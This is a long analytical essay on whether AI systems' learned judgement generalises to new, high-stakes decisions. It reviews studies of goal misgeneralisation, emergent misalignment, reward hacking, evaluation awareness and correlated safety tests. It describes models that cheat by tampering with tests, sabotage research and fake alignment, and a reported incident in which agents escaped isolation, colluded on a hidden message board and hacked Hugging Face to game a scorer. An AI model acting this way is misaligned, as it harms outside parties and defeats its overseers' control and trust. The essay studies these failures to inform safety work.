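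If two texts fit the past equally well and disagree only about the sea, people choose the one they find more plausible, whereas Solomonoff induction favours the one with the shorter program. Human judgement is probably the better guide, and people would quickly reject a text that made a strange exception for important decisions. But people can also find a false text plausible, as 19th-century physicists would have with a text about the aether.

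Christiano saw that the method might be hard to carry out and that its forecasts would be only about as good as a person's. To get better forecasts, he suggested that Z could be a library that nobody would read in full. Two systems would debate what it implied about a question and quote short passages to the judge, so the method would have the same difficulties as debate. He later became less optimistic about compressing so much into a form that people can use. He wrote in the discussion below the post that Z would have to look quite a lot like an ordinary network's own weights to compete with that network.

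One reader asked how a learning method that might itself favour malign hypotheses could safely choose a text that didn't favour them. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, imagined a network that very rarely, and at random, gives a catastrophic answer. Suppose it trains on 1,000 human answers, then answers 10,000 more questions, and each answer has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being catastrophic. It has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method only ensures that answers are good on average and that rare failures need a separate remedy. But he replied that without the method, people wouldn't know which answers were bad, so they couldn't train against them.

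### When people dispute the standard itself

Debate and *Learning the prior* both assume that there is a right answer and that people would recognise the steps towards it. The firm's question about noise and cheap pumping stations may have no such answer.

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question, and as how they cope with distribution shift. Someone who first wonders whether insects deserve moral concern may notice that her usual rules don't fit, feel confused and stop to think. Dai wrote that machine-learning systems extend their training to such cases more or less at random. That description was harsh even in 2019, and today's language models can discuss insects sensibly, but this doesn't show that they notice when their rules stop fitting.

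Philosophy is extremely slow and has no clear end. A proof can settle an argument in mathematics, but philosophers answer each argument with another, and there may be no number of rounds that is always enough. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may change its output at any time. If the output eventually stops changing, it is correct, but an observer can't tell whether the latest change was the last. A judge who had to end an ethics debate after ten rounds might stop just before the argument that would have changed her mind.

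Dai divides philosophy into three parts. People come up with new arguments, they evaluate arguments, and what they have heard gradually changes how they do both. He thinks a system might learn to evaluate arguments by copying people, because they leave plenty of examples. Truly new arguments are rare, so there is little to learn from, and the gradual change happens inside people's heads, where no training data records it. A system that had learned only to evaluate arguments could search for the one it scored highest, but that argument might be excellent or might score well only because of a flaw in what the system had learned.

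One reader suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with each other and with human reasoning that the developers had held back. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could act on conclusions that most of them rated acceptable. Dai replied that every model might fail on whole classes of philosophical problem that nobody would test for, because nobody has yet realised they exist. The firm missed its requirement about irreversible releases for the same reason, though an engineer could have thought of that one quickly.

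### Whether human judgement is a precedent

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, replies that people already know many things that nobody can check. His examples include that stars still exist after they move beyond the part of the universe we can see, and that no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. He argues that evolution selected people for reproduction, and they became able to do philosophy as a by-product. Developers can aim for good philosophy more directly, so he expects AI systems to become better at it than people. He gives about 60% odds that the world could, in principle, build systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

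The examples do show that we can know things we get no feedback on. But we believe in the distant stars because the physics that explains the visible ones also covers them, and it gives no reason for a star to vanish when it passes out of sight. Some questions about the microbe are similar, since the laws that govern a tank will still govern the sea in thirty years. But no theory of pumps, however well tested, implies how much money an hour of sleep is worth.

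Bentham's Bulldog also answers this objection by saying that if moral truths depend on what people would value under ideal conditions, a system could work out those values by studying people. But somebody has to say which conditions are ideal, and people disagree about that too. He also accepts that philosophers are very far from agreement on the hard questions. The human record therefore shows that people can extend their judgement to uncheckable questions, but that they often reach opposite conclusions with great confidence. Judgement of that quality is good enough for an essay, but the record gives only weak grounds for trusting it with a decision that nobody can undo.

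He describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that comes closer to a test. Developers would build several superintelligences with different rules of reasoning. Some might rely heavily on intuition and others on simple theories. The developers would see which did best on checkable questions in science, mathematics and forecasting, and then ask those systems about ethics. This would weed out bad habits of thought, such as ignoring how many people a decision affects. But two systems could forecast equally well and still weigh noise against money differently, and further forecasts would not show which to believe. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that good reasoning may not be enough if a system starts from the wrong moral intuitions.

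Another of his plans relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers would grade the first AI systems, those systems would grade slightly better ones, and so on. If each step had a 95% chance of keeping to the right standard, ten steps in a row would have about a 60% chance. Burns and colleagues tried something similar by having middle-sized models teach larger ones. This helped with chess, where moves are objectively good or bad, but didn't help at all with predicting which replies people prefer. The models were small and the chains were short, so the result isn't decisive, but it is some evidence against the plan. Fin Moorhouse, who interviews researchers for the institute Forethought, also doubts that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

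If very different plans led to the same moral conclusion, that would be some evidence for it, as Bentham's Bulldog says. The evidence would be weaker if all the systems had learned their intuitions from the same human writing. Current models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments, so they offer little support for any of these plans, though that could change quickly.

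Dai would rather protect the process that people already have. He imagines putting able philosophers and AI researchers somewhere safe, with sensible rules of discussion and no deadline, and letting them delegate to any other methods of reasoning they come to trust. A town could hold a similar discussion about its pumping station and install a cheap pump in the meantime, because it can always replace the pump. The microbe would have to stay in its tank until the discussion ended, and according to Dai, nobody could be sure that the discussion had ended.

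## How trained behaviour extends in current language models

AI companies train language models on a limited range of conversations and tasks, then release them to millions of people who ask for things that no trainer anticipated. Soares predicted that abilities would carry over to new situations like these better than good behaviour would, while Millidge predicted the reverse. Researchers can test both predictions on existing models by training a behaviour in one setting and measuring it in another.

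### A coin at the end of the level

The early experiments used small networks that play video games. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still dodging the enemies.

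Some researchers use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one people rewarded. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one only causes accidents.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. This fits the arithmetic of malign hypotheses, where a few cases in which two rules disagree count for more than any number in which they agree. But it is hard to guess how many cases are enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese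 that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they scattered the cheese around that corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until that area was quite large.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that learned the right goal without any reward in the new levels. The standard agent got the coin in 59% of the new levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.5%, and it may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. ACE went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. This is encouraging, but ACE had to practise in the new levels first, and a superintelligence making an unprecedented decision about an ocean couldn't be allowed to practise on oceans.

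### Goals left over from earlier training

Language models are trained in several stages, and the model may keep aims from each stage. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents in small mazes. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object each, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of them to reach a second kind, for a total of 108 agents. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had encountered in training.

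Nothing in the training had told the agents how to choose between two objects, so they might have chosen erratically. Instead, their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, s, for each agent and assumed that the agent prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If A scores one point more than B, the agent prefers A 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should prefer A to C 88% of the time. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object about 90% of the time for pairs that Brown and Young had left out when calculating them.

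An agent trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first goal after the second stage, even if the second goal didn't share them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent trained to seek red crosses and then black crosses would tend to value crosses even more, but care less about black than it would have otherwise. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly.

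These results give some support to both sides. The agents pursued consistent goals that nobody had chosen for the new mazes, which is what MIRI's researchers fear. But Brown and Young built a simple model of the training process that predicted these goals well, even for types of training sequence it had not been fitted to. If developers could predict a language model's goals this way, they might catch a bad one before it caused harm.

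Even in mazes, an earlier experiment can be a poor guide to a later one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. For Brown and Young's agents, shape generally mattered more than colour. The findings don't conflict, because the objects and training differed, but using the first to predict the second would have given the wrong answer.

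### From bad car advice to bank robbery

Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far beyond that task. Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that behaved well and trained them further on code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic replies to general questions. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

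Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. So it mattered what the training examples implied about why someone would write such code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the problem extends beyond code. Working at OpenAI, they trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with 6,000 requests in each. They then asked the models 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

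Training on subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than training on cartoonishly wrong ones. This is a problem for training on questions that people can't check, because a grader is likely to reward subtle mistakes by accident. Rewarding wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. A reward, being a single number, carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may have drawn on something the model had already learned.

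Researchers looked for what was driving the misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, one had an especially strong influence on misalignment. They named it the "toxic persona" because it was most active on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

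Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from human text. Training can make bad car advice more likely by strengthening a character who would give it, and that character has other bad habits too. Both "give bad advice about cars" and "be this kind of person" fit the training examples, and the network's inductive bias favoured the second, at least in part.

This is a serious warning that a small flaw in training can have large effects. But it is also evidence against Taylor's view that training leaves a system with a more or less random goal, because the models extended their training in ways people can recognise. The problem was easy to see because it appeared in answers to ordinary questions, and it would be much harder to catch in a model that gave bad advice only about microbes.

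Wang and colleagues also tested how much bad data it takes to cause broad misalignment. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice examples were wrong, and when three quarters of the code examples were wrong. The toxic persona became more active when only 5% of examples were wrong, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment questions. Developers might therefore be able to use the persona's activity as an early warning. But Wang and colleagues already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and they point out that finding an unknown kind would be harder.

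### When models learn to cheat

Companies often reward cheating by accident. For example, a model might earn full marks on a programming task by tampering with the tests instead of fixing the program. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems were more likely to deceive people, make things up and sabotage oversight, but showed no misalignment when asked general questions.

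In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a broader effect after teaching a model about ways to cheat and then training it on coding tasks from the company's production training. Once the model had learned to cheat on these tasks, it also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research, including the code for the study. Standard safety training in a chat format made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

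Three measures were effective: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment disappeared. Similarly, someone who picks locks on a locksmithing course doesn't usually come to think of herself as a burglar.

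*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that recent evidence suggests cheating generalises widely. How widely seems to depend on the model and the training, since the cheating models that Wang and colleagues studied passed the general questions. If the firm rewards a system for gaming the pressure tests on pipes, this could affect what the system does with the microbe. The firm could reduce that risk with existing methods, provided it knew about the cheating.

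### Good behaviour can spread too

Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment easy to reverse. They took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which removed almost all the misalignment. A similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good examples from an unrelated field seem to have suppressed the general misalignment without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues do not claim that every kind of misalignment would be this easy to fix.

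Anthropic's extra stage of training on a specification of values also helped a model behave better as an agent. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) tries to teach a skill that carries over further. It pairs each training question with a list of principles drawn at random from a large pool, so the model can't succeed by memorising one list and has to learn to reason from whatever principles it receives. The paper tests the method on principles and subjects absent from training, by comparing whole answers and by looking for explicit violations. According to the paper, the skill carries over to new principles.

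This could help with the requirement the firm forgot. If somebody later wrote down "never approve anything irreversible without asking people", the system might apply it sensibly to a microbe without having trained on that principle. The result supports Dewey's idea of training how a system reasons as well as what it answers. Someone would still have to supply the principle, and the people asked would still have to decide whether to approve, without help from the rule.

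Training a model to have good values can also have unwanted side effects. For example, making a model more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give poor advice, according to work cited by Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026). In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, they investigated whether developers could predict such side effects before training.

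They took 66 values from the document that Anthropic uses to describe how its models should behave. They trained separate copies of four open models on single values, and then tested each copy in 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. Suppose a model sides with honesty in a fraction a of the scenarios that involve it, and in a fraction a′ after training on kindness. The effect of kindness on honesty is

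G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and G = (a′ − a) / a otherwise.

If a is 60% and a′ is 70%, training has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%, so G is 0.25. If a′ is instead 45%, the model has lost a quarter of its original honesty, so G is −0.25.

Liu and colleagues compared several ways to predict these effects. Predictions based on how similar the written descriptions of two values were had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects, where 1 would be perfect. Predictions based on the model's internal activity when it applied the values did much better, with a correlation of 0.45. Methods of this type could not have scored above about 0.89, because they treat the effect of kindness on honesty, for example, as the same as the effect of honesty on kindness.

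So people who choose a model's values by reading descriptions of them may have little idea how the values will interact. Internal measurements help, but a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of the effects. That may be enough for choosing between two training plans, but it is far too little to rely on for a decision about the ocean. Still, the measurements are progress towards something Bowkis and colleagues asked for, a way to predict generalisation when nobody can measure it directly.

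### Getting worse through successful training

More training on one kind of task could even make a model worse at another. To show how, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*) labelled every question A or B and trained a small language model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

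Then they rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. It came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. Its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, even though they were the same questions with a different label. The model could still answer them, but training had selected Alice, the character that did best on questions labelled A and refused to answer those labelled B.

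Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse an idealised model with several fixed policies, or ways of behaving. The probability of using policy i is

w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ e^(η_j),

where training adjusts the numbers η to increase the average reward. They prove that policies with less than the best reward fade away. They also prove that if two policies are equally good in training, the one with the larger share at the start pulls further ahead.

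Suppose the firm's system begins with a careful policy (20% share) that approves good valves and refuses the microbe, a reckless policy (40%) that approves both, and a timid policy (40%) that refuses everything. Training on valves rewards the careful and reckless policies equally and gives the timid one nothing. By the time the timid policy's share has fallen to 2%, the reckless policy has 84% and the careful one has 14%, because the system uses the reckless policy more often and so training strengthens it more often. A system that followed Bayes' rule would have kept the ratio of reckless to careful at two to one. In this model, success on ordinary decisions is worse than uninformative, because rewarding it amplifies the system's initial bias.

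In another of their experiments, the tasks were labelled by year. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks, but it still did badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed the problem for that year but left the model as bad as before on 2027 tasks. So a system that developers keep training on each new kind of case may always do badly on the next kind.

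The researchers introduced these failures deliberately, and say that natural ones may look quite different. Their experiments show that such failures can happen but don't measure how often they do. Ordinary training also changes the policies themselves, which the idealised model leaves out. MIRI's critics could fairly point out that nobody has found an Alice and a Bob in a model built for normal use.

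### What models say and what agents do

Much of the evidence about models' values comes from asking them questions. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) doubt that the answers tell us much about what an agent built from the same model would do. An agent works inside software that feeds it information and turns its outputs into actions.

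A questionnaire might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. A real agent in that position might be reading messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files and an email that mentions a new version of some model. It would have to work out that the email meant its own replacement, and nobody would have suggested that it copy itself. It could also do many things besides answering yes or no.

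The difference between answering a questionnaire and acting could make an agent safer than its answers suggest, because the harmful action might never occur to it, or less safe, because it might drift into that action without recognising it as the one in the questionnaire. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think much of today's alignment training has the same weakness as questionnaires, because it also works on answers to described situations. They call their case preliminary and the question open, but MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, which behaved well in chat-like tests and badly as an agent, is an example of the gap they describe.

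This limits what we can conclude from several of the successes. Liu and colleagues' scenarios are descriptions of situations, as were most of the questions that showed emergent misalignment going away. A system that says it would consult the coastal towns about the microbe has shown that it knows the right answer, but not that it would consult them in the middle of a long project.

### The attack on Hugging Face

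In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents acted far outside their intended setting during a test of how well the company's models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

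METR (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt's (2026) summary of findings by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. They were mistaken about the scorer, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

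OpenAI traces much of this to training. It allows some models to work together on a shared task, and it believes that their habit of communicating spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. It also found that one of the training runs behind the main model had rewarded increasingly elaborate forms of cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board.

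If this account is right, the incident resembles CoinRun on a larger scale. Persistence, teamwork and finding a way round obstacles had been useful in training, and the agents kept using them competently where nobody wanted them to. But OpenAI was investigating its own accident and can't rerun the training to check each cause. METR and Redwood did not set out to verify OpenAI's explanation.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and that most went ahead anyway. One argued that the task was impossible and that its peers were hacking too. This is a problem for the hope that a model's caution can make up for missing training data, because an agent can notice that it has left the intended setting and still continue.

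Asking for permission didn't always help either. One agent hesitated because the users had not asked it to attack a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. The theorems about asking for help don't cover this case, because they assume that a trustworthy mentor answers.

However, some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and one declined to go along with an exploit because it considered it off-task. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, so this doesn't look much like a treacherous turn. The tests also ran without most of the safeguards in customers' versions. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure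 in the same kind of test.

That is a large improvement, but it also shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on its surroundings. If a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would still have joined. Seven could be enough, because hundreds of agents were using one agent's method of access within hours.

### Why none of these decisions was pivotal

The attack had real victims, and nobody can make stolen data secret again. But the damage was limited, and people noticed it, though late. OpenAI shut the agents out, strengthened its controls and began to change its training. These systems therefore still counted as weaker AI, whereas a release into the ocean would leave the firm nothing to repair.

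The other studies are further from a pivotal decision because of the method they use. To measure how often a system does something, researchers have to repeat the situation. Brown and Young ran each of their agents through 27,600 mazes and could reset every maze. Researchers also need to know which behaviour counts as good, so they choose cases that they or another model can judge. The method would give no result for a decision that happens once and that nobody can judge.

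Results from low-stakes tests may also fail to carry over to important decisions, if a system treats those decisions differently or can tell that it is being tested. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the closest thing to a pivotal decision was a question about what the model would do if it ruled the world, and the researchers could delete the model and start again whatever it answered.

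## What tests of weaker systems can show about stronger ones

The firm can't rehearse releasing the microbe, but it can test its system on simulated releases and in sealed tanks, then judge what the results imply about the sea. Developers of a superintelligence would also have to draw conclusions from substitute tests, and those conclusions could be wrong even if every test result was accurate.

### Proxies and shared assumptions

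Bowkis and colleagues call the conclusion of such an argument an overall safety assessment. In their case, it is an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system isn't scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers can't safely test for this by giving a powerful system the chance to do serious harm, so they measure proxies, such as answers to honesty tests, the behaviour of weaker models and signals inside the network. People then have to judge how much each proxy reveals about scheming, and they may misjudge this in the same way every time.

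Even accurate pieces of evidence can add up to a false conclusion. Ten research papers that each find the next system probably isn't scheming could all be wrong at once if they all rely on the same false theory of why models behave as they do. Scheming could then be much more likely than the ten papers together seem to show.

Suppose the firm runs five tests for a tendency to approve irreversible projects without asking anyone, and each test misses this fault 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.1^5, or once in 100,000. Now suppose all five assume that the system acts in simulations as it does in real work. If there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false, and none of the tests would reveal the fault in that case, all five miss it at least about 5% of the time, which is 5,000 times as often.

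Suppose the engineers initially put the chance of the fault at 20%, and a sound system always passes. After five passes, the chance that the system has the fault is about 1 in 400,000 if the tests are independent, but about 1 in 80 if they share the assumption. A sixth test that shares the assumption would leave the chance at about 1 in 80. A much cruder test that missed half of all faults but didn't rely on simulations would lower it to about 1 in 160. The firm should therefore care more about what its tests assume than about how many it runs.

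Shared errors can be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of results can depend on each other even when no two of them do. Suppose two independent tests each miss a fault half the time, and a third misses it exactly when the first two agree. Any pair of these tests looks independent, but all three miss the fault a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new system learns to influence its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at the same time.

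Using AI systems to do the research may make this worse, because copies of one model share their training and probably many of their mistakes. In an analysis described in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI warn that an agent's consistent blind spots can end up in the tests meant to catch them.

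None of this shows that a particular assessment is wrong. The 5% in the example is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for any test of scheming. But someone who assesses a risk at one in 100,000 is also claiming that the assessment's shared assumptions are at least that reliable, and it is difficult to see how anyone could know that today.

### Letting each generation vouch for the next

One plan for reaching superintelligence safely is to go in small steps. People would first confirm that today's AI agents aren't scheming. Those agents would then help assess a slightly more capable generation, which would help assess the next, and so on. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current generation to manage.

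If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, ten in a row have about a 60% chance of all being right, as in the plan for AI systems to grade each other's philosophy. If each has a 99.5% chance, the figure is about 95%. Both calculations assume that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.

Dropping the first assumption can help, because shared errors make a long chain of assessments less likely to contain a mistake, even though they weaken a set of tests of one system. If all ten assessments depend on one theory that has a 95% chance of being true, and nothing else can go wrong, there is a 95% chance that all ten are correct. However, the tenth assessment is then no more likely than the first to expose a false theory.

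There is also good reason to expect later agents to repair inherited faults, since they will be more capable and can reread earlier work and retest older models. If each generation has a 50% chance of finding and fixing a fault it inherits, the chance that the tenth system is sound rises from 60% to about 91%. Science has often corrected itself this way. For example, physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory.

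Bowkis and colleagues reply that this works best in fields where people can easily test their ideas. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anybody finds the mistake. In the example with repairs, the 91% figure applies to a firm that asks only the tenth system about a microbe. The chance that all ten systems are sound is still only 60%, and if every generation makes a pivotal decision, a later repair may come too late. A scheming system might also prevent the repair by hiding the fault from its successors' assessors.

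Early test results look fairly encouraging. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. But they caution that their tests might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

### When a system recognises a test

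A system with a perfect test record may be following the rule "behave well" or the rule "behave well during tests". If it can recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, there is a distribution shift between testing and use, and more tests that it recognises can't show which rule it follows.

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, edited models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being in a test. This changed how often the models took covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Also in 2025, Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

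*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would earn 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three companies' model families. These scores may overstate how often models recognise tests in practice, because a model that can sort transcripts when asked may not consider the question unprompted.

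More recently, Anthropic looked for test awareness without asking the model. It used tools that read a network's internal activity to find cases in which a model treated its situation as a test and this affected a real choice. Such cases appeared in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that two models from other developers, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are in a test.

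Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about tests had little effect on their behaviour, and another that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also mentions that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

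A model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so. The developers of the model Beam compare how often it mentions tests during evaluations and in real traffic, which is a sensible check on whether the evaluations look realistic. But their *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a lack of such remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, show how models' suspicion that they are being tested can spoil a comparison between generations. At UK AISI, they gave eight models simulated security tasks and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and three later Anthropic models in 1% or less. These results don't establish how much of the improvement came from better alignment, because Mythos 5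 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later models did so much more often. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The results for GPT-6 Astra are even harder to interpret. OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks. In UK AISI's simulated security tasks, however, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for Sol. Both results could be accurate, since the tasks were different. Astra also labelled its tools' outputs as fabricated in 89% of UK AISI's runs, so it may have behaved worse because it treated the tasks as harmless.

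A system can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software developer while stating that the developer was simulated. When the researchers later recreated the situation with more evidence that the developer was real, the model often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. The firm's system might approve the microbe because it assumes the ocean is simulated, as Matolcsi's oracle assumed about the war. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

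Redwood Research proposes measuring how well a model can detect audits and hide things from them. A clean audit is strong evidence that a model has no faults only if the model could not have hidden them. A superintelligence would probably be very good at detecting audits and hiding faults, so clean audits of weaker systems don't show that a clean audit of a stronger one would be reliable.

### Predicting the next model

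Researchers on each side could record their predictions before developers train a much more capable model. For example, people who trust learned judgement might give a 90% chance that the next model will still ask before doing anything irreversible, while people who expect a sharp left turn might give 50%. If the model does ask, the odds would shift towards the first group by a factor of 1.8. Five such successes in independent tests would shift them by a factor of about 19. A single failure would shift them by a factor of five the other way.

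Successes with weaker systems can help settle the dispute only if the two sides make different predictions about those systems. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that they also expect good behaviour from any system too weak to take over, and then the successes would not be evidence against their view. Soares could make his view much easier to test by naming in advance the levels of ability that would change his mind if systems passed them without a sharp left turn.

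Predictions about a stronger model also have to account for how developers will train it. UK AISI found no clear link between how capable models were and how often they tried to cheat on its security tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Details of training, including alignment training, mattered a great deal. Extrapolating a trend from weaker models could therefore mislead people about a stronger one. Liu and colleagues' method of predicting how training on one value affects others is a step towards a better approach, though its predictions are still rough.

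Even a long run of correct predictions would not test whether learning methods still work in a system that could take over, or for decisions that nobody can score.

### Holding back whole kinds of decision

The firm could train its system to be careful with files and trees, leave out every example about buildings, medicines and living things, and then test the system on those. If the system asked before knocking down a listed wall, that would support the view that learned judgement carries over. If it reported uncertainty and held back, that would support the intermediate view, which relies on caution. If it confidently approved the demolition, that would support MIRI's view.

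This test is closer to a pivotal decision than a test on more files would be, but it produces evidence slowly. Three thousand cases drawn from 20 kinds of decision are only 20 trials of whether care extends to a new kind. If the system passed all 20, the firm could be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 14% of kinds. Even this assumes that the decision about the microbe is like a random draw from the same collection.

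It is also hard to test a language model on material it hasn't seen, because its training data includes much of the internet. Using research finished after that data was collected avoids part of this problem. As with other tests whose answers somebody knows, success would provide little evidence about how the model handles questions that nobody can check.

### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers can also check how well their tests work by training a model to have a particular fault, then seeing whether auditors who don't know about the fault can find it. They have already built models with hidden objectives and models whose deceptive behaviour survives safety training. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for research, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

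The firm could replace the invented numbers in the five-test calculation with measured ones by planting faults in models, running all five tests on each model, and counting how often every test misses the fault. If at least one test caught the fault in each of 59 models, the firm could be 95% confident that all five tests together miss fewer than 5% of such faults. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 models, each with a different fault.

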